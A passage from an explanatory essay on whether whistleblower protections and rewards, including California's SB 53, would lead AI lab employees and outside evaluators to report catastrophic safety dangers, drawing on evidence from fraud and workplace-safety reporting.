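Her position would also be different if sharing results with the nonprofit were part of her job, because any dispute would then be about what the lab had authorised. NPR reported that this was one of the issues in OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

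Someone at the nonprofit who found the danger while testing the model for the lab might have even less protection. SB 53 does not cover outside evaluators, and Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill would also leave them out because the lab does not employ them.

### Whether protection and rewards increase reporting

Evidence from other industries suggests that paying whistleblowers increases reporting more reliably than legally protecting their jobs. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money it recovers. Healthcare also differs from other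 industries in ways unrelated to the reward, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

The same researchers found no increase in the share of frauds that employees exposed after Sarbanes-Oxley gave them legal protection. One reason may be that the protection was hard to enforce. Richard Moberly, a law professor, found that employees won only 3.6% of the early Sarbanes-Oxley cases that government investigators decided. Gitau and colleagues report that officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

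Reducing the financial loss from dismissal seems to encourage reporting. Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that workers made more complaints about workplace safety when their state increased unemployment benefits. These complaints are closer to the situation in AI labs than fraud reports are, because the workers were reporting danger. But unemployment benefits would hardly matter to an engineer with millions of dollars in unvested shares.

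Rewards can also discourage people from reporting. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel surveyed more than 2,000 employees about hypothetical misconduct and found that a payment could be unnecessary, or even counterproductive, when people already felt a strong moral duty to report. Many safety researchers presumably feel such a duty.

Whistleblower rewards would also be hard to design for AI safety. They are usually paid out of a fine, and a company can't be fined for a danger that breaks no law. Even if a company violates SB 53's safety rules, the maximum penalty is $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000, a fifth of the average OpenAI employee's stock award in 2025.

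### When the reason for silence is loyalty

Protection from dismissal does little to persuade an employee who stays silent because she believes that a report would set her lab back and help less careful rivals get ahead. A law could still change her mind if it made a report less harmful to her lab or more likely to prevent a disaster.

Confidentiality reduces the harm a report can do to the lab. Because the attorney general's copy is exempt from public records requests, an employee who accepts the race argument can warn the state without giving competitors the lab's methods or a scandal to exploit. Rules that bind every lab also reduce the harm, since her lab loses less of its lead when the law delays its rivals too.

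A change in the law could also make reporting seem less like a betrayal. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but LawAI points out that the law does not require them to report catastrophic dangers that have not yet caused harm. SB 53 leaves those warnings to individual employees. If the company had to report such dangers, an employee who raised one would be helping it obey the law.

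SB 53 does less to convince a loyal employee that a report would achieve anything. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a lab has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established responsibility for catastrophic AI risks. The employee could reasonably conclude that her report would embarrass the lab without changing what it does.

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these legal changes makes loyal staff more willing to report. From January 2027, California's attorney general must give the legislature an annual, anonymised summary of the reports it has reviewed from covered employees. These summaries should show whether employees use the law.
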